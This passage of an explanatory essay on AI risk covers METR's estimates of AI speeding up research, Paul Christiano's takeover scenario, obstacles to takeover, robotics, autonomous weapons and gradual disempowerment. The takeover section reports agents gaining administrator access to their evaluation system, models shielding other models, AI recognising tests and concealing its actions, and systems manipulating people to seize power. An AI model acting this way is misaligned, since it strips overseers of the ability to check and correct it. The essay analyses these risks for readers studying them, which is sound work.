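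Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Unreleased models also affect the result. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been one jump but no general change of pace.

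Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the evidence was commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. His reply, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also mentions METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

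In May, METR (2026) had criticised the research section of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before taking it over completely. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

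A doubled pace is evidence that *s* is greater than 1, but whether progress accelerates also depends on *d*. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the work. Cunningham and co-authors find that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an explosion. Both findings could be right, because AI can speed up research today without making each improvement come sooner than the last.

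In November Christiano put the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier, but said that the data deserved low confidence. One of his reasons was that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. He thinks the same could happen in AI research, which is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but also attracts far more money.

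### Christiano's account of a takeover

In his November lectures and interviews, Christiano described how a takeover might begin inside an AI company. He expects that as the company leaves more of its research to AI, large parts of the work will become extremely hard for people to follow. People would then have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, although AI can hide what it is doing.

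These systems would have learned in training to get high scores, and Christiano expects them to keep pursuing that aim in the real world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running their evaluation. Far more capable agents might likewise take over whatever grades them, and would then have a reason to stop anyone from taking it back. Taking back control could have consequences the company couldn't bear. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano said "it would be hard for humanity to recover".

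Ajeya Cotra, another of the attack's investigators, has described a similar path from the company to the state. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes the passage, in which a rogue swarm gains control of the AI company and the development of its future systems. By then governments and armies may depend on those systems, which would let the swarm seize military power.

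Such a swarm would not have to fight everyone at once. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano told his Toronto audience an AI system could "recruit human allies" or "play off humans with conflicting goals". For example, it might offer a weaker country help against a stronger one. People could accept such help without wanting AI to rule, or even knowing what they were helping.

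The account depends heavily on control of a company's computers growing into control of much else. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares many of Christiano's fears, calls this a key point of disagreement and suggests several ways the process might stop. The system might get its reward and stop seeking more control. It might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage.

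Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each stage of such a story needs its own evidence. Something has to go wrong, the failure has to spread, people have to fail to stop it, and they have to be unable to recover. The summer's incidents are strong evidence for the first stage and some evidence for the second, since the attack crossed from one company to another. They count against the third, because both companies regained control. A defender of Christiano's account would say that the companies regained control because the agents were still weak, which could be tested only with more capable systems.

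### Why switching it off might fail

People control the electricity, but to end the danger by cutting it off, they would have to notice the danger, agree on what was happening, and reach every machine that mattered. Christiano sees problems with each of these steps.

Tests may not reveal the danger in time, because AI systems can recognise tests and already adjust their behaviour to what the tester seems to want. Christiano also doubts that AI companies' risk-assessment methods are good enough to show when things are starting to go wrong.

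Even after a warning, people might disagree about who was responsible. In Christiano's example, a government takes drastic action to shut AI down, and the AI system spreads confusion. Ordinary people can't tell whether AI is out of control or whether the government or a technology company is abusing it. If many suspect a government coup, some will resist the shutdown in good faith.

A series of technical failures in November 2026 shows how easily such confusion can arise without AI. Disruptions hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence could be responsible. He also said he was 98 per cent certain that the failures weren't cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK, the failures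 had ordinary causes, including a new router, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. In a real attack, officials might make the opposite mistake and attribute the disruption to an ordinary fault.

A shutdown would also be expensive, especially for a country or company whose rivals kept their systems running. Christiano is particularly worried that the United States might decide development was unsafe only after an adversary had obtained the technology. He thinks security at the leading AI companies is too weak to prevent such a theft. If thieves had already copied a model's weights, turning off the original would leave their copies running. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could protect a model from a determined state once it was running across the largest cloud services.

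This is why Christiano wants companies to slow down before they see an emergency. He suggests that "our brakes are not good enough" already, and that better ones should be built before companies train larger models. His argument makes a late shutdown look much less reliable, but it doesn't show that one would fail. A sufficiently frightened government might accept enormous disruption, as many did during the Covid-19 pandemic, and it could cut the power to a data centre before settling who was to blame.

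### Obstacles to a takeover

A swarm of advanced agents needs large amounts of specialised hardware. A botnet of home and office devices would be a poor substitute, because most of them can't run a large model at a useful speed. Data centres full of AI chips use as much electricity as a town and have owners and addresses, so they are easier to find than the software running in them. A rogue copy in a commercial data centre could look like any other customer's program, and shutting down the whole building might also cut off hospitals and banks.

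Defenders can use AI too. A company can have thousands of agents search its own programs for weaknesses, with access to the source code and permission to make repairs, while an intruder has less information and must avoid attention. But the intruder needs only one weakness that the defenders have missed or not yet repaired. The defending systems also have to be trustworthy. If they are copies of the attacker, or have learned the same unwanted goals, they might protect it, as some models in the experiments on peer preservation protected other models.

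Systems from different developers may have different goals. A system pursuing a high score at one company would have little reason to help a rival company's system take control of the world, and might gain more by exposing it. This conflict of goals protects people only as long as no single system is far ahead of the rest. Rival systems might also make a deal that excluded people. No evidence so far shows how systems with really different goals would treat one another when the stakes were this high.

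The greatest difficulty is probably the step from skill at computer tasks to governing people. A test has a fixed goal, a clear score and usually another attempt after a failure, while a ruler has to keep food, money and electricity moving among millions of people who may strike, hide or fight. A failed coup also seldom gets a second attempt. Christiano answers that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be good enough at learning from experience to leave people very little chance. AI systems do sometimes apply their skills in new settings, but no experiment has tested anything close to this.

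Software would have particular difficulty overcoming armed force. Steckler, a former US military company commander, was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He argues that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. In his view, they would have to capture an arsenal, build one, or persuade armies not to fight. He doubts that the US military will hand over control quickly, since it used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Threats might not work either. Rendall and colleagues cite worries that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and destroy its nuclear deterrent. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker.

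Steckler admits that a system could overcome any single obstacle, but thinks it very unlikely that it would overcome all of them. If a takeover required five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be about 3 per cent. This assumes the steps are independent, but a system clever enough for one would probably do well at the others. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is strong enough to succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Each step taken alone still has a 50 per cent chance, but the chance of completing all five rises to nearly 13 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but a long list of obstacles is less reassuring if one very capable system could overcome most of them.

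Software depends on people to run power stations, repair machines and make new chips, so greater intelligence would not remove every obstacle to overpowering human institutions.

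## Would a takeover need robots, and how capable are they?

AI software would not need robots to rule people if it could "entice or coerce people" into doing its physical work, such as running power stations and making chips. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, and blames Hollywood and the media for the misconception that robots would be necessary. He notes that the people who did the most damage in history were not the strongest. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to get millions of others to fight for them, and software can produce words too.

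In one takeover scenario Ord describes, an AI system hides thousands of copies of itself on badly protected computers, takes over millions more, and steals money through them. It then pays or blackmails people to work for it. By this stage it is about as powerful as a rich criminal organisation and much harder to eliminate. Human criminals have already done all of this over the internet, but none has gone on to take over the world. Ord is vaguer about that last step. His suggestions include manipulating national leaders and developing new weapons.

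Matthew Butterick argues in *Domination* that a machine at war with people would have little reason to use mechanical soldiers when simpler methods exist that take fewer resources. He calls the belief that it would use them the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer system in the *Terminator* films.

But Ord's dictators also depended on the people they ruled. Stalin could not have fed his army if every farmer and railway worker had stopped work. An AI system would depend on people even more, because it could not keep running without them. Technicians replace the parts that fail in a data centre, engineers keep the electricity grid stable, and new chips come from factories with suppliers in many countries. Ord's argument shows that a machine might rule through people without robots, but not that it could do without people.

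AI's dependence on human labour is weak protection against subjugation. A ruler that needs its subjects is vulnerable to strikes and sabotage, but people could use that power only if they knew who was ruling them and acted together. A technician at a power station might work for years for a company that an AI system secretly controlled, as long as the wages arrived.

Machines' need for human maintenance protects people better against extinction than against takeover. A system that planned ahead to keep itself running would not kill the people who maintained it, which is why Butler expected machines to treat people kindly. But a system whose only goal could be reached this week might kill them even if it would then break down next month. A system with a longer-term goal could keep a small captive workforce while it built robots, and nobody knows how small that workforce could be. Once robots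 could do all the maintenance, including their own, the machines would no longer have a practical reason to keep anyone alive.

### Robots at work in 2026

Most of today's robots could not replace a repair crew. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 per cent more than a year earlier. A typical one is a programmable arm fixed in place. Of the 600,000 or so that factories installed in 2025, 59 per cent move parts or load other machines and 16 per cent weld or solder, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. These arms are very reliable, largely because people have arranged the factory so that each part arrives in the same position. The federation also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, nearly half of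 them for transport and logistics.

Humanoid robots, which companies build in roughly the shape of a person to work in buildings designed for people, are far less common than other robots. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), Chinese producers shipped 14,400 in 2025, about eight in ten of the world's total, which implies roughly 18,000 worldwide. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use. If both counts define a humanoid in the same way, more than half of the machines went to other buyers, such as laboratories and schools.

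Deliveries of humanoid robots rose quickly in 2026. ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months. Counterpoint's count for the first half of the year was over 22,000, while a rival firm quoted in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) found about 19,100. The largest maker, AgiBot of Shanghai, advertises Counterpoint's figure of 9,700 robots for that half-year. The rival firm credits it with 8,400, so AgiBot's claim may be a little high but is credible.

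These numbers are a poor measure of how much useful work the robots do. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to robots that greet, guide and entertain the public, and AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one Chinese group of theme parks by the end of the year. Counterpoint still describes most factory and warehouse projects as trials. According to Taralej's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), carmakers that test humanoids usually have fewer than ten, and some buyers use the machines only to collect training data for AI.

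Exceptions include robots from the Chinese company Galbot, which have moved from a trial to daily work in pharmacies, and some AgiBot models, which load machines and assemble parts in electronics and car-parts factories. Pharmacy work is a harder test than a demonstration because the stock changes and the shop may stay open all night.

Reports about the industry can also be badly wrong. Ekonomim's *Dünya devinin fabrikalarında 400 bin robot insanlarla birlikte çalışacak* said that Toyota would put 400,000 humanoids in its factories. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that most of these would be conventional industrial machines, many of them replacing old equipment. Toyota has not approved a budget for the robots.

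### From camera image to movement

Engineers used to program an industrial arm's movements one by one. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. It works much like the language models described earlier, but it also outputs actions.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Software divides the camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also turns each piece of an instruction, such as "put the apple in the bowl", into a list of numbers. The network combines these lists and predicts a short string of whole numbers, each from 0 to 255. Three set how far the robot's hand should move in each direction, three set how it should turn, and one sets how far the gripper should open.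 If one command can move the hand up to 5 centimetres left or right, the 256 possible values divide that 10-centimetre range into steps of about 0.4 millimetres. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes another image, and the process repeats.

The network learns these numbers largely from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the images and movements, and the network learns to predict what the person did. RT-2 had also learned from pictures and text on the web, so it could sometimes pick out an object that had never appeared in its robot training. Its largest version could produce only one to three commands a second, which is too slow to catch a slipping glass. Later systems often predict several movements at once, or use a smaller, faster network to control the motors.

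Small errors add up over a long task. A robot that completes each step 98 per cent of the time will finish a 20-step task only about 67 per cent of the time, if the errors are independent and it cannot correct them. That success rate is good enough for a video, because the maker can choose the best attempt, but a production line that repeats the task 1,000 times a day would have more than 300 failures daily.

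People still help robots with much of this. According to Scientific American, most humanoids are still learning from human operators or in simulators. A photograph published with Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026) shows a student using a remote control to make a humanoid grasp an object at a robot competition in October 2026. In a video that left out the student, the robot would appear to be acting on its own.

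### Brooks on the sense of touch

Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that more training of the current kind will not give humanoids skilful hands. Brooks co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and has built robots for decades. His present company sells warehouse robots on wheels, so he competes with the firms he criticises.

Tesla and the American robot maker Figure had said they would train humanoids mainly on video of people doing manual tasks. They hoped to repeat the gains that large amounts of data had brought to speech recognition, image recognition and language. Brooks replies that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech recognition, for example, uses sound-processing methods from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a signal a listener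 needs. Nobody has a comparable way of recording, storing and replaying touch. A video of a hand shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, or the slight slip that makes a person tighten their grip.

People rely heavily on this missing touch information. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and the task took about four times as long.

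She did light the match, though. She could still see it and feel forces in the rest of her hand, which suggests that a robot with good vision and crude touch might do many jobs slowly. Slowness would not matter much for some purposes, since a robot that took four times as long as a person to change a part in a data centre could still keep the centre running.

Brooks also thinks researchers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A typical system learns which movement to make in response to what its sensors detect at that moment. People seem to follow a plan, such as pulling out a match, turning it and striking it, and use touch to adjust each stage. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Jensen Huang had said a solution was only a few years away, but he runs Nvidia, which sells chips to robot makers.

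Newer results challenge Brooks less than they might seem to. Ekonomim reports that Toyota's ELEY, a wheeled robot with two-fingered grippers, could fold a T-shirt almost without error after doing it 1,500 times over two weeks. Brooks had already quoted a colleague, Benjie Holson, on why robots can fold towels and T-shirts. The task needs only a simple pinching grip, little force and a precision of one to three centimetres, and a camera can show whether the grip has worked. Holson suggested harder tests, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

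Robot makers are also adding touch. AgiBot's offshoot AgiLink has announced a hand with touch sensors over its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026), and says it has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands of various kinds. If the new hand works as advertised, it would supply some of the data that Brooks said was missing and support his view that video was not enough. Sensors alone do not make a hand skilful, though, and showing skill would take an independent test on tasks such as Holson's. The pharmacy robots would challenge Brooks's forecast more directly if they turned out to save their owners money.

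### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that human brains handle seeing and moving superbly, and without apparent effort, because animals have been evolving these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in his view it seems hard only because people are not yet good at it.

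If Moravec's paradox holds, AI will surpass people at planning and persuasion well before it can fix a water pump. During that period, a machine might rule by directing people, but it would still need them for physical work such as repairs.

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan criticized the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026. He points out that nobody has tested it. A fair test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Researchers instead focus on the tasks that interest them. Nobody discusses judging the brightness of an image, because it is easy for both people and computers, and few serious researchers work on predicting stock prices, because that is hard for both.

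Suppose there are 100 tasks: 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for machines. Across all 100, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But if researchers ignore the first 50, every remaining task fits Moravec's rule, so the choice of tasks alone could create the paradox.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation, because reasoning about the real world may depend on the older abilities that Moravec set apart from it. According to a defence of the explanation published by Epoch AI, a research institute, evolution should have improved a skill most if the skill is very old and strongly affects survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. According to the same piece, this is not decisive, since evolution might have reached a good design early and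 had little left to improve.

Narayanan argues convincingly that Moravec's paradox is not a general law, but robots in 2026 do lag behind chatbots, whatever the reason. Whether the law holds matters more for predicting how long the lag will last, and Narayanan warns against taking "false comfort" from it. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until it improved dramatically around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind that breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book. Robot hands could improve in the same way, and their present lag is poor evidence that they won't.

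But he expects even a breakthrough to spread slowly. Electric power took about 40 years to replace steam in factories, and Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago.

### How long to a billion robots?

A billion humanoids would be a workforce on the scale of humanity's own. Counterpoint expects deliveries to pass 50,000 in 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and the nine-month count makes that plausible. Reaching one billion deliveries a year from there would take a 20,000-fold increase, or a little more than 14 doublings.

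| Pace of growth | Time for each doubling | Time until deliveries reach a billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids from 2025 to 2026 (about 18,000 to 50,000) | 8 months | about 10 years |
| One doubling a year | 12 months | about 14 years |
| The forecast reported by WAM (60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030) | 16 months | about 19 years |
| Industrial robot installations in 2025 (up 11 per cent) | 6.6 years | about 95 years |

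The growth in the first row is the least likely to continue, because new products often grow fast from a tiny base. But if each robot lasted five years, 200 million deliveries a year would be enough to maintain a billion working robots, and reaching that rate takes only 12 doublings. Keeping AI hardware running might also take far fewer than a billion robots, since most human work has nothing to do with chips or electricity.

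Bulk raw materials would probably not be the main obstacle. ELEY weighs about 50 kilograms, so a billion machines like it would weigh 50 million tonnes, less than half the weight of the cars the world makes in a year. Electricity would be a larger burden. If each robot used 500 watts around the clock, a billion would need 500 gigawatts, roughly a seventh of the world's average electricity consumption.

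Specialised parts could slow growth sooner. Elon Musk has said that nearly all the components of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, are new and have no existing supply chain. Motors need strong magnets, joints need precise gears, and every robot needs batteries and a processor. Fingers are a particular problem because, according to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed ones strong and durable enough for industrial use.

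Demand could run out before any of these. Theme parks need a limited number of guides, and later doublings would depend on robots that do ordinary work more cheaply than people. Governments can also intervene. Chinese regulators have already moved to slow stock market listings by humanoid companies. Nearly all the world's humanoids come from China, so its government could halt most production.

The main constraint on a takeover is human labour in robot factories. As long as people assemble the machines and mine the materials, they can halt production by refusing to work. If robots could do all of that work, their numbers could grow without human help, and much faster if each robot needed only a few months to build another. No factory is close to this, because even the most automated ones depend on people to repair the equipment and on suppliers that employ many more people.

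### Machines that already use force

A robot does not need skilful hands to kill. Armed drones are robots, and Russia and Ukraine have each built enormous numbers of them. Some rely on human operators much more than others.

| Weapon | What people decide | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Small drone with a remote pilot | The target and the moment of attack | Little beyond keeping itself steady |
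| Drone with homing software | The target | The last stretch of the flight |
| Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles in search of enemy radar | When to launch it and where it searches | Which radar to hit |
| Phalanx, an American ship's gun, in automatic mode | When to turn it on and off | Which incoming missiles or aircraft to fire at |

Weapons that select their own targets, such as Harpy and Phalanx, have existed for decades, since before modern AI. Both detect a simple signal, such as a radar beam or an object approaching at high speed. Telling a soldier from a farmer is much harder, but AI image recognition has made armies more willing to try. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had killed anyone while operating this way.

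American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. A Defense Department directive updated in 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and commanders can exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. A person is still in command, but may not know whom the weapon will hit.

Drones would do little to reduce an AI system's need for people. Soldiers and technicians build, charge and arm them and carry them to the front, and a small battery-powered drone can usually fly for less than an hour. A system that seized a fleet in the air could attack once before it needed people to recharge and rearm the drones. Drones would help a system much more if it ruled through people because, as in an AI-enabled coup, they could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire.

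Ordinary military problems push armies to remove the pilot. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between pilot and drone. Some units respond by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which keeps the pilot in control but limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Others install software that can finish the attack after the signal is lost. Commanders may choose the software only to get more drones to their targets, but nobody can call back a drone that is attacking without a signal.

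## Could people lose control without any machine seeking it?

Armies that replace a drone's pilot with software give up some control because it helps them win. People could lose control of much larger things in the same way, through many useful decisions to let AI do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden takeover and without any AI system seeking power. The argument also appeared at a machine-learning conference as a position paper, which makes a case rather than reporting an experiment.

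They begin with two reasons why institutions serve people. The first is that people deliberately control them by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. The second, which they think may matter more, is that institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a religion needs believers. An institution that treats these people badly enough will eventually weaken. If AI did the work and produced the revenue, the institution could treat them badly and still thrive.

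### The economy, the state and culture

Consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending in the American economy. About 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, a share that has hardly changed in a century. Most people earn the money they spend, so firms make what workers want to buy. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and firms would sell mainly to the owners of AI, to governments and to one another. A farmer might then earn more by leasing land to a data centre than by growing food.

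Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than today but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because automated industries outbid them for land and energy.

Governments have needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and loyal soldiers. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this need helped spread public schooling and the vote, and helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. Their co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

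The paper uses "culture" broadly, to include beliefs and customs as well as art. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can also write, recommend and repeat ideas, including ones that are bad for people. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is weak evidence that culture can spread without people, because it did little harm and still depended on people who found it entertaining enough to share.

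The three systems can damage one another as well as correct one another. Voters can regulate companies and journalists can expose governments, but tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, win weaker rules, and replace more workers. People who have grown fond of an AI companion may vote against restricting it.

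A remedy for one system can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI firms and pays everybody an income, it may prevent poverty, but people then depend on the government for their living and the government depends less on them.

### A government that doesn't need its workers' taxes

Suppose a government raises 100 billion dollars a year, 80 billion from taxes on wages and 20 billion from taxes on companies. Automation then doubles its revenue to 200 billion, with 10 billion from taxes on wages and 190 billion from taxes on automated firms. In this invented example, the government's incentives would change because most of its revenue would come from automated firms instead of workers' wages.

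| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost if a tenth of the wages disappear | 8 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of the company profits disappear | 2 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| Net gain from a training scheme that costs 5 billion and raises wages by a tenth | 3 billion | −4 billion |

Before automation, even a government that cared only about money would have paid for the training scheme and tried to keep workers from leaving the country. After automation, it can afford the scheme more easily but has no financial reason to pay for it. A threat by firms to move abroad has also become almost five times as serious.

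The example leaves out elections. A government that voters can remove still has to please them, wherever it gets its money. Automation by itself would therefore not take away anyone's rights, but it would remove one reason governments have to respect them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and proposes taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to do so. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are rich monarchies that spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government, which looks more like relative disempowerment.

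Norway also earns a great deal from oil. It was a democracy before it found the oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can outlast some of the financial pressure that supported them. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody did.

### Why people might not stop it

Competition could lead people to hand over control even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Suppose one insurance company has an employee check every claim its AI handles, while another lets its AI settle claims in seconds at half the cost. Customers move to the second company, and the first has to drop its checks or close, even though the managers of both companies might have preferred to keep the checks.

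Duvenaud expects moral as well as financial pressure to replace people with machines. Once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that insists on a human surgeon will seem to be risking the patient's life. Countries face similar pressure, because one that limits AI may become poorer and weaker than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might then be the ones where people have the least influence.

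The handover also becomes harder to reverse as it proceeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how, once a company uses AI to work faster than people can follow, it needs more AI to keep up, and its staff lose the skills they would need to take charge again. Young people who expect AI to make those skills worthless may never learn them.

People might have no obvious moment to object to losing control. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and collapse only later, before automation is complete. By the time workers had a reason to resist, they would have less power to do so than when they were doing well.

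Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, describes a less visible loss of control in an interview in Homeland Security Newswire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*. An AI system can control a decision without making it, by choosing which options people see. For example, a minister might choose freely among three budgets without knowing that the software had discarded a fourth. Boudreaux thinks this might feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to be getting easier.

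### Would owners and voters keep control?

Under present law, AI systems own nothing. If they earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to people who own capital, as Tom Davidson, who has studied AI-enabled coups, points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025. He adds that even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people. *How to Count AIs*, a 2026 law paper, likewise answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

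Legal control can outlast real control, though. The British tax authority collects money in the name of the king, who has no say in how the government spends it. Ownership also depends on courts and police to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but someone who lost the shares they lived on in a fully automated economy could not.

British history also gives the sceptics an argument, since kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was beheaded. Davidson asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power when they could have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned but everybody loses power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned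 AI.

That guess has no calculation behind it, but he asks a good question, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about how the most powerful people would lose control. Davidson still agrees that wealth and power could become extremely concentrated without anyone plotting to seize them. Most people own too little capital to be among the winners, so they could lose nearly all their influence while a small group of owners kept theirs.

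He also challenges the assumption that handing over decisions is bad. An aligned system might be wiser and less selfish than the people it replaced, and might give them more of what they wanted. This is a fair reply to anyone who counts every delegated decision as a loss. But people who could no longer take decisions back would depend entirely on the system staying aligned.

### Hasn't automation always left people in charge?

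Two centuries of machinery have not made workers unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues use the stable share of income that goes to labour to show how much the economy needs people, but that stability is also evidence that the need can survive enormous technical change. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Someone using a calculator still has to know what to calculate, but AI might eventually do that part too, and then do whatever new work people turned to.

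Many economists would answer that there is always more work to do, and that people could find jobs at some wage even if machines were better at everything. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but he thinks employers might not find hiring people worth the trouble, just as few would want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. Whether he is right depends on how capable and cheap AI becomes. People will probably also keep much physical work for longer than office work, because robots' hands are clumsy.

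People have also resisted automation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises stories of gradual disempowerment for treating the public as onlookers. He recalls the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects countries to develop differently, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

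These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose control smoothly and worldwide, but weaker reasons to expect people to win, since the textile mills and threshing machines stayed. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers, and automation reduces that need. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with AI surveillance and automated police might stop a revolt before it grew.

### Could obedient AI protect people?

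If everyone had an AI system that served them faithfully, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them vote, bargain and organise. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons why it might not be enough.

People can see a disaster coming and still fail to cooperate to prevent it, as happened before some wars. Online video is a smaller example. Many viewers regret the time they spend on clickbait, and many producers would rather make something better, but they lose their audience if they do. Giving each producer a loyal AI system would not change what attracts viewers.

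His second reason is that governments may not let citizens have fully loyal systems. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should refuse to help build a bomb. A government could also make citizens' systems refuse to help organise an effective protest, while its own systems did whatever it asked.

Davidson is more hopeful about cooperation, because only a few states and companies lead in AI and they deal with each other repeatedly. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. This extra time is an advantage over a sudden takeover if people use it before they lose the skills and bargaining power to respond.

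Davidson describes one version that he found more convincing than he had expected. In it, AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and people who profit from using them adopt beliefs that justify using them. These people prefer AI that plays down the danger, and companies sell it to them.

### How much have people already handed over?

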